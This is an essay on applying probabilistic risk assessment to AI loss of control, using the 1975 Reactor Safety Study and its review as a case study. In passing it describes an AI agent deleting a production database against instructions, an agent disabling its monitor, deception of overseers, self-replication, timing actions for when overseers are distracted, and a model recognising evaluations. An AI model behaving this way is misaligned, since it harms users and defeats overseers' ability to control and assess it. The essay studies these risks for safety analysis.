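# Can probabilistic risk assessment credibly quantify loss of control over AI systems?

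## Fault trees, event trees and what it would mean to put a number on loss of control

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates the likelihood and severity of accidents that are too rare to judge from past cases. Analysts model the chains of failures that could lead to an accident, put a probability on each failure and combine the probabilities. The method comes from the nuclear and aerospace industries of the mid-twentieth century. Its first large-scale application was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, a US government estimate of the danger from nuclear power plants.

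In the last two years, people have tried to apply probabilistic risk assessment to AI, particularly to *loss of control*, in which one or more AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. There is no record of such disasters from which to estimate a rate. Nuclear engineers also had hardly any record of reactor accidents when they began using the method, so their experience is worth studying.

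### Risk as the answer to three questions

The definition of risk that engineering students still learn comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. A risk analysis, they proposed, answers three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each scenario *s* then has a probability *p* and a measure of damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set of these triplets:

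R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), … }

A common shortcut is to multiply probability by damage and sum the products to get an expected loss. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a page from an engineering textbook, expresses this loss in euros per year. Kaplan and Garrick thought the shortcut misleading. An accident that kills ten people once in a thousand years and one that kills ten thousand once in a million years both average 0.01 deaths per year, but hardly anyone would treat them alike. Kaplan and Garrick instead plotted a curve showing the probability of each level of damage or worse.

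The obvious objection to any list of scenarios is that it is incomplete. Critics had raised this objection to the Reactor Safety Study, and Garrick later called it the most prominent criticism of quantitative risk analysis. Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding an "other" category for everything the analysts had not thought of, and asking what probability to assign it. Analysts always have at least one piece of evidence for that estimate, which is that nothing in the category has happened yet, since any scenario that had happened would be listed separately.

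If a kind of accident has not occurred in *T* years of comparable operation, frequencies much above 3/*T* per year are hard to believe, because at 3/*T* the chance of seeing none would be e⁻³, about 5%. Three thousand reactor-years without a given accident put the ceiling near one in a thousand per year. Three years of capable AI agents without one put it near once a year, which rules out almost nothing. Even this assumes that the years are comparable, when each new model differs from the one before. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, made the same point with laboratory mice. If a hundred mice stay healthy after a small dose, the experimenter learns that illness is not common, but not whether it is rare or extremely rare.

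### Two small trees

Analysts use two kinds of diagram to find and combine scenarios. An *event tree* starts from an initiating event and works forwards through the success or failure of each barrier (any equipment, procedure or person meant to stop the accident). A *fault tree* starts from a failure and works backwards to the combinations of smaller failures that would cause it.

Take an invented industrial plant that overheats if it loses cooling water. The main pump stops about once in ten years. A backup pump should then start, and it fails to deliver water one time in a hundred. If it fails, an operator should shut the plant down by hand, and under that pressure operators fail one time in ten. The event tree has three ends:

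| What happens after the main pump stops | Calculation | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Backup pump works | 0.1 × 0.99 | 0.099 |
| Backup fails, operator shuts the plant down | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.9 | 0.0009 |
| Backup fails, operator fails, plant overheats | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 0.0001 |

The undesired outcome whose probability the model computes is the *top event*. Here it is overheating, at one in ten thousand per year.

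The backup pump's figure of one in a hundred has to come from somewhere. With a long enough record of test starts, the engineers could simply count. Without one, they build a fault tree:

- Backup pump delivers no water (OR gate: either of these is enough)
  - The pump itself breaks: 0.004
  - The pump has no electricity (AND gate: it takes both of these)
    - The grid supply is down: 0.06
    - The diesel generator fails to start: 0.1

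At an AND gate the probabilities multiply if the failures are independent, which gives 0.06 × 0.1 = 0.006. At an OR gate they add, minus the small probability that both happen, so the result is just under 0.004 + 0.006 = 0.010. This gives the one in a hundred in the event tree.

Multiplying the probabilities makes the method powerful, because even mediocre barriers can combine to give a very small probability of failure, but it is also the step most likely to mislead. The operator's one in ten has to be the failure rate *given that the backup pump has already failed*. A flood that reached both the pump and the control room would defeat both barriers together, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

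With different labels, the same event tree could describe an AI accident in which an agent tries to switch off the software that monitors it, an automated check misses the attempt, and staff do not stop the agent in time. The arithmetic would be the same. But classical PRA assumes that analysts can identify and specify most failure modes in advance, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which grew out of a workshop of 22 specialists. A pump can break in a limited number of ways, but a general-purpose model works in open-ended settings, its decision logic is opaque, and it can fail in ways that mask the error in its output.

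### How often, and how sure

An estimate of "one in ten thousand per year" can leave two kinds of uncertainty unstated. The first is chance variation, which no amount of study removes. Even someone who knew the plant's true accident frequency could not say in which year an accident would happen. The second is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and shrinks with more evidence. Nobody knows the true frequency exactly, because the test records are short and the operator's figure is partly a guess.

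Kaplan and Garrick distinguished frequency from probability. A *frequency* is the result of repeated trials, and at least in principle someone could measure it. A *probability* is a degree of confidence. They defined its scale by imagining a draw of one coupon from a thousand numbered ones. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence a person should have of drawing number 632 or lower, and the same scale applies to a horse race. Kaplan later explained that pumps that start and stop all year have a frequency, while a single mission to Mars has only a probability. Where a frequency exists but nobody has measured it, the analyst should draw a probability curve over its possible values, which Kaplan considered the most useful form of all.

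For a plant, it is easy to convert a frequency into a probability. If overheating has a frequency of one in ten thousand per year, the probability that it ever happens during a forty-year working life is about 0.4%. The worst kinds of loss of control allow no such conversion, because humanity could go extinct only once and the world of 2026 is not a repeat trial of the world of 2024. A figure for that event can only be a degree of belief, and it means very little unless it refers to a stated period. Kaplan and Garrick would not have objected to a degree of belief as such, since they wrote that when data are short "there is nothing else one can do but use probability."

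They also held that two rational people with the same total evidence must assign the same probabilities. That is fine as an ideal, but specialists who have read the same papers on AI disagree widely about the danger. An analyst has to account for that disagreement, which a *point estimate*, a single number without its range, leaves out.

A single figure is ambiguous as well as less candid. If the engineers' best guess for the plant is one in ten thousand per year, they might also see a 5% chance that the true frequency is more than ten times higher and a 5% chance that it is more than ten times lower. Under the usual assumption of a lognormal distribution (a bell curve over orders of magnitude), the median is one in ten thousand but the mean is about 2.7 in ten thousand, because the high values pull it up. Both figures honestly summarise the same beliefs, but a reader given only one cannot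 tell whether it is the median or the mean.

### What would count as the event

A top event needs a clear boundary so that analysts can tell whether it has occurred. Reactor analysts compute the frequency of core damage, which they can check for after an accident by opening the vessel and inspecting the core. Loss of control has no agreed boundary, and the two definitions with the broadest backing differ widely on where it lies.

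The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, describes loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Under the definition in the International AI Safety Report of 2025, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, AI systems must "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, compares the two definitions. One of its examples is a coding agent that wiped a company's live database after its user had told it to change nothing. This was loss of control on a literal reading of the Code, because the user had failed to "reliably direct" the agent, but not under the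 Safety Report's definition, because taking back control was simple.

Stix and colleagues proposed three degrees for sorting such cases. *Deviation* causes some harm and is easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control causes great damage and is hard but possible to contain. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the main example. They reserve the term "loss of control" for the last two.

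| Event | EU Code, read literally | Safety Report | Stix and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent deletes a live database against instructions | Yes | No | Deviation |
| An AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and recovery is slow | Yes | Probably | Bounded |
| AI causes human extinction | Yes | Yes | Strict |
| People hand over decisions gradually until they cannot take them back | Arguably | Yes | Outside their scope |

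They set the line between Deviation and the other categories at about $1.4 billion of economic damage. This is the $1 billion threshold that a 2011 US government risk assessment used for a cyberattack on data, adjusted for inflation. To see what writers on loss of control have in mind, they drew 40 scenarios from 130 works. Only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage, which ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion. Eight of the 12 were Bounded and four were Strict.

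Stix and colleagues' vocabulary is helpful, though they say its boundaries are not exact. This is a problem for PRA because the estimated probability depends on where the boundary is drawn. The 2011 assessment used a threshold of only $100 million for hurricanes and for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, so using the threshold from either of those rows would have moved the boundary by a factor of ten or more. The chart has two axes, severity and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt), but Stix and colleagues lacked separate data and used the same dollar figure for both, so in practice it has one axis. On the literal reading of the Code, the probability of loss of control this year is 1, while there has never been a case of the Strict degree. Two analysts who agree about every fact could therefore publish figures many orders of magnitude apart because they define loss of control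 differently.

Stix and colleagues argue, probably correctly, that the Code's drafters cannot have meant the literal reading, because the Code treats loss of control as a "systemic risk" with a significant effect on the EU market. Others accept a wide definition. Chin (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, defines control through the "setting and getting of goals" and concludes that people have long been able to lose some of it to quite ordinary AI. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, consider control lost once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. They leave out the gradual handover of decisions, which the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, an international statement of research priorities, expressly includes.

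That gradual route fits a fault tree worst, because the gates need events that either happen or do not. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) contrasts the older view of loss of control, as a threshold that a system crosses, with newer accounts in which it accumulates through drift and dependency. Stix and colleagues concede that it can be a "creeping problem", with no identifiable moment at which control was lost. Even sudden loss of control may need more than one tree. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) separates adversarial cases, in which a system intentionally undermines human control, from accidental ones, such as many systems interacting too fast for anyone to intervene. It prescribes different responses to each, which means different barriers.

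The Code's text, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes at length, then lists possible sources of the risk, including deception, self-replication, power-seeking and misalignment (a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend). In a fault tree, these belong below the top event. The top event would have to be more like this: within a year of its release, a developer's model runs for more than three days on computers that nobody can switch off, and does over $1.4 billion of damage. An observer could tell whether that had happened, but the definition would leave out much of what people fear.

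### Three tests for an estimate

Suppose someone has settled on a top event and published a number. Three tests help to decide whether to believe it.

Kaplan wanted the evidence to determine the probability curves, with no room for mood or politics, but for AI the evidence is thin. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication. They assessed whether each study measured what it set out to measure and whether its findings would hold outside the laboratory. No study rated highly on the second question. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible" overall and stressed that this describes the quality of the evidence and is not a probability. An analyst who enters 0.3 for "the model deceives its overseers" cannot trace that figure to these studies.

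Such evidence also goes out of date quickly. Uuk and colleagues rated situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, "weakly implausible" based on models available up to mid-2025. The *Singapore Consensus* describes a newer model, Anthropic's Claude 4.6, that commented so often on being tested that Apollo Research concluded its evaluations could not give reliable evidence of the model's alignment. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's document calls the assessment of loss of control "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science".

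A stated uncertainty range is too narrow if it reflects only one team's doubts about its own inputs, when other competent teams would have chosen different inputs or drawn a different tree. It is also too narrow if it makes no allowance for missing scenarios, which Kaplan and Garrick put in an "other" category.

A PRA estimate can be refuted, but mostly indirectly, through its components and through near misses. Ten years without an accident at the invented plant would be almost no evidence for or against a figure of one in ten thousand per year. But if the backup pump failed 8 times in 100 test starts, we could reject the claim that it fails one time in a hundred, because a pump that reliable would do so badly in only about one of every 100,000 such sets of 100 starts. An estimate built from components that nobody can test cannot be refuted even in this indirect way.

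### Four uses of a number

Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, observes that qualitative assessments yield adjectives, such as a "small" risk. A number can do more than an adjective, but the tests should be applied much more strictly for some uses of the number than for others.

Comparing safeguards is the least demanding use of probabilistic risk assessment. If a plant replaces an operator who fails one time in ten with an automatic shutdown that fails one time in fifty, the risk of overheating falls fivefold, whether the main pump stops once a decade or once a month. Kaplan and Garrick disliked the term "relative risk" because they thought people resorted to it when they did not trust their absolute figures. They preferred to compare the full risk curves for two designs. But when both designs share the same uncertain inputs, their curves can be wide and overlapping even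 though the ratio between their risks is known quite well. The ratio still needs evidence. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute by a former ExxonMobil risk assessor, estimates "very roughly" that an international ban on superintelligence would cut the risk of human extinction by a factor of ten to a hundred. The essay offers no data for this estimate, so it is best read as an opinion.

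To decide which scenarios to work on first, analysts only need to put them in the right order. Refineries do this with a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against consequence, where estimates to the nearest power of ten are good enough. Any such ranking leaves out scenarios that nobody has thought of.

Compliance with a threshold is stricter, because the estimate has to fall on the correct side of it. If the limit were two in ten thousand per year, the invented plant would pass on its median estimate and fail on its mean. Limits vary a great deal. According to the MIRI essay, well-run refineries routinely accept about a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of one death from a single source, while NASA's limit for losing a crew is 1 in 270 per mission. Spaceflight has at least had enough crewed launches to measure the actual failure rate, which has been nearer 1 in 100 by the essay's account.

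A statement of absolute risk gives the probability of the disaster as a figure the public can rely on. It has to pass all three tests with nothing cancelling out. The Reactor Safety Study set out to make such a statement.

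## The Reactor Safety Study of 1975

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, began the study in the summer of 1972. The AEC already had estimates of how many people a reactor accident could kill, but no credible estimate of how likely such an accident was.

### Why the AEC wanted a number

Brookhaven National Laboratory produced the first estimate of deaths from a reactor accident in 1957, in a report numbered WASH-740. It found that 3,400 people could die if a reactor lost its cooling water and both the emergency cooling and the containment building failed. According to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), the AEC polled experts on the probability and settled on something like one in a million per reactor-year, while admitting that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure. Some experts refused to answer. According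 to *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), a history named after the later study's report number, they feared that giving a number would lend credence to the idea that anyone could work one out.

A 1965 update raised Brookhaven's worst case to perhaps 45,000 deaths because reactors had grown. The AEC sought a probability for such an accident and got two estimates. Planning Research Corporation, working from a short operating record, could conclude only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of reactor operation, which would allow up to two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. The other estimate combined judgement with failure data and put the probability between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ per year. At the widest, the two results differed by thirteen orders of magnitude. The regulatory staff thought them useless, and the AEC did not publish the update.

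Manufacturers' figures were no better. General Electric estimated that the chance of a reactor failing to shut down when needed was less than one in 400 trillion, while outside experts put it between one in 100 and one in 10,000. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, called General Electric's estimate "nonsense" and told his superiors that the company was using "fake probabilities".

By then the AEC could hardly avoid the question. In 1966 its advisers had realised that a molten core in one of the new, larger reactors might break through the containment building. The agency could no longer argue that containment would hold in every accident, so it had to argue that the worst accidents were very improbable. When Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked to see the unpublished update, the AEC refused but promised him a new study. The new Environmental Protection Agency also wanted evidence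 that the worst accidents were too unlikely to consider.

In March 1972 Hanauer met Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, to plan the study. Rasmussen persuaded him that it was possible, but Hanauer still wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Rasmussen himself warned that the result would lack precision. He became the part-time director, and Saul Levine of the AEC ran the project day to day. The study took 60 people three years and cost about four million dollars. The team was formally independent, though it worked mostly at AEC headquarters and about ten of its members were AEC employees.

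The study's sponsors hoped for a favorable result. The AEC's general manager thought the study would "bury" WASH-740. James Ramey, an influential commissioner, said he was against the study if it showed one human life lost. He also added a comparison with everyday risks. In May 1973, before he had done much fault-tree work, Rasmussen gave the commissioners a rough figure of one in a million for a core melt with serious health consequences. They let him go ahead. That September he told Congress that he expected the results to be "fairly favorable".

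### From two plants to 140,000 cases

Congress abolished the AEC before the team had finished, and the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the final report in October 1975. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) bases its analysis on one plant of each reactor type then in commercial use. Surry Unit 1 in Virginia has a pressurised-water reactor, and Peach Bottom Unit 2 in Pennsylvania has a boiling-water reactor. Each was the largest of its type about to start up.

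The analysts first identified where a plant's radioactivity was. Most of it was in the reactor core, and much of that could escape only if the fuel melted. Any accident that mattered to the public therefore had to involve either a core melt or the much smaller stock in the spent-fuel pool. Fuel melts when nothing carries its heat away, and it still produces heat after the reactor shuts down because the fragments of split atoms keep decaying.

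Two groups of initiating events could leave the core without cooling. The first group consisted of breaks in the cooling system, which the team sorted by size. The second consisted of *transients*, disturbances that require the reactor to shut down, such as a loss of power from the grid. A typical plant had about ten transients a year.

The team had meant to use fault trees throughout. These worked well for a single system, such as a set of pumps, but poorly for interactions between safety systems. The analysts therefore adapted the decision trees that businesses used and called the result event trees. In their teaching example, a large pipe breaks, and each of four barriers then works or fails: electric power, emergency cooling, the removal of radioactivity from the air inside the building, and containment. That makes 16 possible paths, but about half disappear because none of the other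 three barriers can work without electricity. The full trees for Surry contained roughly 1,000 sequences that ended in a core melt. To keep the trees manageable, the analysts counted a partly working system as failed and a partly melted core as fully melted, which tends to overstate the risk.

Each branch of an event tree needed a probability, and the analysts calculated most of these using fault trees. They broke each system down into parts that had failure records. Reactors had run for too few years to provide enough of these, so the team also used data on pumps, valves and switches from coal- and oil-fired power stations and chemical plants, where conditions were often similar. Specialists raised the failure rates for parts that would have to work in radiation or hot steam.

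These rates were rough, with ranges that spanned a factor of 10 or 100 for a typical part and 1,000 for a few. A computer drew a value for each part from its range, calculated the failure probability of the whole system, and repeated this many times to get a range for the system. The team reported that its calculated probabilities closely matched the records for whole systems, where such records existed. The study therefore passed the indirect kind of test that is possible for a PRA estimate, but only for systems that had failed often enough to leave a record.

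The team included human errors in the same trees as equipment failures. After a large pipe break, for example, the emergency pumps first draw water from a tank, and then operators must realign the system to recirculate the water that has collected in the building. The team estimated that this second phase would fail roughly once in a hundred such accidents, largely because of human error. It also included mistakes in testing and maintenance, and looked for places where one operator could repeat the same mistake on several pieces of equipment. In many systems, human error contributed more to the probability of failure than hardware failures did.

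The analysts then reduced Surry's sequences to 38 physically distinct cases and grouped those into nine release categories, seven of which involved a core melt. About 70% of the core's iodine escapes in category 2, where the containment ruptures, but only about 0.002% escapes in category 7, where the molten core sinks through the floor into the ground.

Finally, a consequence model estimated the deaths, illnesses and property damage that releases would cause. It combined the releases with weather records from six typical locations and census figures for the areas around 68 reactor sites, and it assumed that people downwind would evacuate. There were 140,000 combinations of release, weather and population. The team calculated the probability of each combination by multiplying the probabilities of its three parts, because it saw no strong connection between them.

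### One accident from start to finish

In one of the most important accident sequences for Surry, the plant loses grid power and, with it, the normal means of removing heat. An auxiliary feedwater system should then take over, but it also fails.

| Step | Probability | Frequency per year so far |
|---|---|---|
| The plant loses grid power | 0.2 per year | 0.2 |
| Auxiliary feedwater fails | 0.00015 | 0.00003 |
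| Grid power does not return within about an hour, and the core melts | 0.2 | 0.000006 |
| Power does not return in time to run the containment's safety systems | 0.5 | 0.000003 |
| Pressure ruptures the containment | 0.6 | 0.000002 |

The result is a category 2 release about once in 500,000 years, which is about a quarter of the total frequency the team estimated for category 2.

The second row is a conditional probability, like the one needed for the invented plant in the previous section. With grid power available, auxiliary feedwater would fail 4 times in 100,000 demands. Without grid power, it would fail 15 times, because some of the pumps then depended on diesel generators, and Surry's two units shared a generator that could serve only one of them at a time. Using the figure for when grid power is available would have understated the danger almost fourfold.

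The evidence behind the numbers also differs in quality. Power cuts had happened often enough at plants for the team to count them and see how long they lasted. The feedwater figure came from a fault tree built on records of part failures. Nobody had seen a molten core burst a containment building, so the 0.6 rests on calculations of how the core and the building would behave.

### One in 20,000

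Adding up the categories in which the core melts gives a yearly chance of a core melt of about 60 in a million for Surry and 29 in a million for Peach Bottom. The first hundred large US plants were to include about twice as many reactors of Surry's type as of Peach Bottom's. Weighting the two figures accordingly gives an average of 50 in a million, or one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, which is the study's best-known figure. For a hundred reactors, that meant a 1 in 200 chance of a core melt each year.

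The team put an error factor of 5 either way on its probabilities, which gives a range for core melt from one in 100,000 to one in 4,000. This is narrower than the range for many single parts. Independent errors partly cancel when analysts add up many sequences, but the factor allows little for a missing branch or a badly drawn tree, and a 1978 review judged that the team had understated its uncertainty. The operating record did little to test the estimate. American commercial and military reactors had run for almost 2,000 reactor-years without an accident that affected the public, which is consistent with a core melt frequency of one in 20,000 per reactor-year. It is also consistent with a frequency ten times higher, at which there would still be a 37% chance of 2,000 reactor-years without a melt.

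The Reactor Safety Study estimated that most core melts would kill nobody in the short term and that about one in 170 would kill more than ten people. Its worst case was 3,300 early deaths, with a probability of one in a billion per reactor-year. WASH-740 had estimated almost the same death toll but had not given it a probability.

The executive summary set these results beside other hazards:

| Hazard in the United States | 100 or more deaths | 1,000 or more deaths | Main basis |
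|---|---|---|---|
| Air crashes | Once in 2 years | Once in 2,000 years | Records, then extrapolation |
| Fires | Once in 7 years | Once in 200 years | Records, then extrapolation |
| Hurricanes | Once in 5 years | Once in 25 years | Records |
| Earthquakes | Once in 20 years | Once in 50 years | Records and damage estimates |
| Meteorites | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 1,000,000 years | Calculation |
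| 100 nuclear reactors | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 1,000,000 years | Calculation |

The last column, which is not in the summary, matters because anyone could check the rate of air crashes against a list of air crashes, whereas the reactor figure depended on every tree and every assumption behind it. Dixy Lee Ray, the last chairman of the AEC, went further when she presented the first results to Congress in 1974. As Bartel recounts, she compared the odds of a major accident to those of drawing four of a kind at poker twice. Poker odds are known exactly and each deal is independent of the last, but both points were in doubt for the reactors.

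A second problem was that the comparison covered only deaths soon after the accident. The team explained in a footnote that it had no data on the long-term effects of other disasters. Radiation kills mostly through cancers that appear much later. The full report put early deaths from a hundred reactors at an average of 0.003 per year and later cancer deaths at 0.07 per year. The cancer rate would last for about thirty years after an accident, so the later deaths come to roughly 700 times as many as the early ones. The summary put the chance that a person living near a reactor would die in an accident there at one in five billion per year, a figure that leaves out nearly all the deaths the team expected.

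The 1975 study said that society, not its authors, should decide what level of risk was acceptable. But in a 2011 NRC blog post, *The Reactor Safety Study*, Wellock concluded that the study's summary had presented the low probabilities with a confidence that obscured how uncertain they were. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary in 1979.

### What earlier analysis had missed

Before the study, regulators had concentrated on a few dramatic accidents, above all the sudden rupture of a large pipe. They reasoned that emergency systems that could handle such a rupture could handle anything smaller. Rasmussen's team found that the smaller accidents were more dangerous. At Surry, the team estimated that breaks between half an inch and two inches across would lead to a core melt about 20 times in a million years, and breaks of more than six inches only 3 times. Small breaks were ten times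 as likely as large ones, and the high-pressure pumps that dealt with them were not much more reliable than the low-pressure pumps for large breaks. Rupture of the reactor vessel, perhaps the most frightening accident, hardly affected the total frequency of core melts.

At Peach Bottom, nearly all the risk came from transients, which were routine events. The systems that removed heat after a transient were estimated to fail fewer than two times in a million each time they were needed, but the plant needed them ten times a year, which raised the overall chance of a failure.

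The study's finding that operators mattered was also new. Regulators had spent years arguing about pipes and pumps, but the fault trees showed that an operator who turned the wrong valve, or left one closed after a test, could matter as much as an equipment failure. The accident at Three Mile Island four years later involved both a small break and operator error.

Some of the study's findings suggested a remedy. At Surry, two valves in a row kept high-pressure cooling water out of pipes that could not withstand the pressure. If one valve stuck open, nobody would notice, and if the second then broke, water and radioactivity would escape outside the containment building. This sequence accounted for about half the frequency of category 2 releases. The team calculated that testing the valves separately every month would make the accident about twenty times less likely.

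These findings are more reliable than the headline figure because they compare risks within one plant. Small breaks would still have outranked large ones if every estimate had been five times too low. The headline figure did surprise people, however. According to Wellock, nuclear experts had long treated a meltdown as a one-in-a-million event, and the draft report of 1974 put it at one in 17,000. The team deserves credit for publishing a figure so much higher than its sponsors expected.

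### What an AI assessor would have to do without

Rasmussen's team could rely on the design of a plant like Surry staying fixed. It still advised against applying its results to more than a hundred reactors or for more than about five years, because later plants would differ. AI developers replace their models within months and change the models' tools and permissions in between. The team could also argue that newer plants would probably be safer, so its estimates would err on the high side. A newer AI model may be better behaved than the last one, but it is usually also more capable, so an old estimate could be too high or too low.

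A reactor also has parts that an analyst can list, as do the safeguards around an AI model, such as monitoring software and access controls. But nobody can divide the model itself into such parts, so a fault tree for "the model tries to disable its monitor" soon reaches an event that the analyst cannot break down further.

AI developers also have no equivalent of the records from coal-fired power stations. A pump does much the same work in a coal-fired plant as in a nuclear one, but it is unclear how much the failures of one AI model reveal about the next. Developers can, however, run the same test on a model thousands of times at little cost, which was impossible with reactor meltdowns. But a model, unlike a pump, may recognise the test, as Claude 4.6 did.

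The team's greatest advantage may have been knowing that the radioactivity was in the core and that the fuel had to melt before much of it could escape. The team conceded that it could not prove its list of accidents was complete, but even an accident nobody had imagined would have to melt the fuel first. Loss of control has no known bottleneck of this kind. An AI system might copy itself to other computers, deceive the people in charge of it or gradually take over their decisions, and these routes need not have any step in common.

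The calculation also assumed that the timing of a reactor accident did not depend on the weather, so Rasmussen's team could multiply the probability of a release by the probability of wind blowing towards a city. A misaligned AI system might wait until its overseers were busy, in which case the two events would not be independent and their probabilities could not be multiplied this way. The only intelligent opponent the team had to consider was a saboteur, and the team left sabotage out of its figures because it could find no convincing way to estimate the probability.

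## The Lewis review and the withdrawal of the study's summary

Physicists doubted the Reactor Safety Study's probabilities before its final version came out. In April 1975 twelve scientists and engineers under the physicist Harold Lewis finished a year-long review of reactor safety for the American Physical Society. They saw no reason for serious short-term concern about accidents, according to their summary, printed that July in Physics Today's *Nuclear reactor safety*. They also thought that fault trees and event trees could show where a reactor was weak, but they had no confidence in "the calculated absolute values of the probabilities" in the study's draft. Because they lacked the resources to check those calculations, they based this judgement on experience with very rare events. They did make their own estimate of the harm, using the draft's radioactive releases and medical references,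 and arrived at substantially larger long-term consequences than the draft had.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of nuclear power, published a review in August 1977. Its most damaging material concerned quality assurance, the inspections that check whether builders and operators have kept to a plant's design. Gilbert, a member of Rasmussen's team, had described two ways of treating the subject. The team could gather only evidence that the inspections worked, or start from the defects that inspectors had found. Gilbert preferred the second, but the final report left out a long draft section on the inspections. The Union's director, Daniel Ford, called this deliberate dishonesty.

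Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, investigated and rejected the charge, though one of the seven members dissociated himself from that part of the report. They still found it hard to understand how the team could have seriously considered collecting only favourable evidence. Gilbert told them that the facts in the omitted section were indisputable, but that opponents of nuclear power could have misused them. The risk of misuse is a bad reason for leaving facts out of a risk assessment, even if nobody meant to deceive.

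In March 1977 Morris Udall, the congressman who chaired the House committee overseeing nuclear policy, asked the NRC to have a group that included critics write a new executive summary of the study. The NRC refused because the existing summary represented its writers' views, and instead offered a review of the criticisms and the method. Lewis chaired the committee that carried out the review, and its other six members included past critics, past defenders and people who had taken no side.

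The committee was not entirely independent of the study or the NRC. Saul Levine, who had run the Reactor Safety Study day to day, recruited Lewis and helped him draft the charter and the list of members. Robert Budnitz, a committee member, took a senior research post at the NRC a month before the committee reported. These ties make the committee's harsher findings more believable, and perhaps justify slightly more caution about its praise.

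### A sound method and an unreliable total

Lewis and colleagues thought it wrong to call fault trees and event trees fundamentally flawed, since they are "just an implementation of logic". The trees do have trouble representing differences of degree, such as a valve that leaks rather than sticking open or shut, or a fire that can be small or large, early or late. But the main difficulties lay in the data, the statistics and the modelling of the plant. The committee wanted the NRC to use the method much more, particularly for deciding what to research and inspect. It complained that the NRC had made little use of the study's best results, on small pipe breaks, transients and human error.

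The committee could not say whether the study's probability of a core melt was too high or too low, because it found errors in both directions and saw no way to weigh them against each other. The study's team had overstated the danger by often adopting the cautious assumptions that regulators use and by giving operators almost no credit for improvising during an accident. The team had also understated it, mainly by treating common-cause failures poorly and perhaps by missing some accident sequences.

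The review group was divided over missing accident sequences. No tree can be complete in a mathematical sense, so the members asked whether the study team had overlooked any sequence that would at least double the total risk. Nobody had found one in the three years since publication. Some members concluded that unknown sequences might raise the estimate by a small multiple but not by a factor of ten. Frank von Hippel, a physicist at Princeton, doubted that anyone could be so confident about a machine as complex as a reactor. He questioned whether the method could ever show that the chance of a core melt was well below the limit set by operating experience.

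Von Hippel's objection is the most serious in the report, although it appears only in footnotes. The largest reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a melt, so by the 3/*T* rule the upper limit on the melt rate was about one in 100 per reactor-year. The study's estimate of one in 20,000 was 200 times lower. The operating record could not support that difference, which rested entirely on the event and fault trees and their inputs.

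### How the range came out too narrow

The committee was sure that the study's error factor of 5 was too small but declined to suggest another number.

The review gave several reasons. Rasmussen's team had studied two reactors and applied the results to a hundred without widening the uncertainty range, even though reactors differ. Many of the plants lacked an automatic pump shutdown that, at Peach Bottom, made one kind of accident ten times less likely to melt the core. The team also based some of its probability curves for parts on only a few data points. Its rule for dependent failures, which the next section explains, could replace two guesses that differed by a factor of a million with a single figure between them, and the rest of the calculation then didn't reflect the disagreement.

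Arithmetic that looks correct can also make an uncertainty range too narrow. Suppose analysts believe that 25 accident sequences are equally likely, but know the frequency of each only to within a factor of ten either way. If the 25 errors are independent, the high and low estimates will partly cancel, and the total will be uncertain by about a factor of two either way. But if all 25 estimates depend on the same valve records, or on the same engineer's opinion, one mistake moves them all together, and the total is as uncertain as each of its parts, a factor of ten. If the analysts' computer draws a separate random value for each sequence, it will produce the narrow range in both cases.

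The experts who set uncertainty ranges can also be too similar in their views. A panel of medical specialists had advised the team on how many cancers a given dose of radiation would cause. The committee thought the panel did honest work but did not represent the full range of scholarly opinion, so its ranges were too narrow. The study allowed for up to three times as many cancer deaths as its central estimate. The committee thought that a factor of five, and certainly no more than ten, would cover most of the disagreement among biologists.

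### Medians and means

The study reported medians, which some readers mistook for means. When a distribution is skewed toward high values, the mean is higher than the median, and the mean gives the chance of an accident next year.

Lewis and colleagues thought this "should not have been a major issue". Anyone who knows the median and the spread of a lognormal distribution can work out the mean, so in their view the study's only failing was to give readers too little warning. They were right about the mathematics, but they had also found that the stated spread was too small. A wider spread raises the mean even if the median stays where it is:

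| Range either way, if one in 20,000 is the median | Mean frequency of a core melt per reactor-year |
|---|---|
| Factor of 5, as stated | About 1 in 12,000 |
| Factor of 10 | About 1 in 7,500 |
| Factor of 20 | About 1 in 3,800 |

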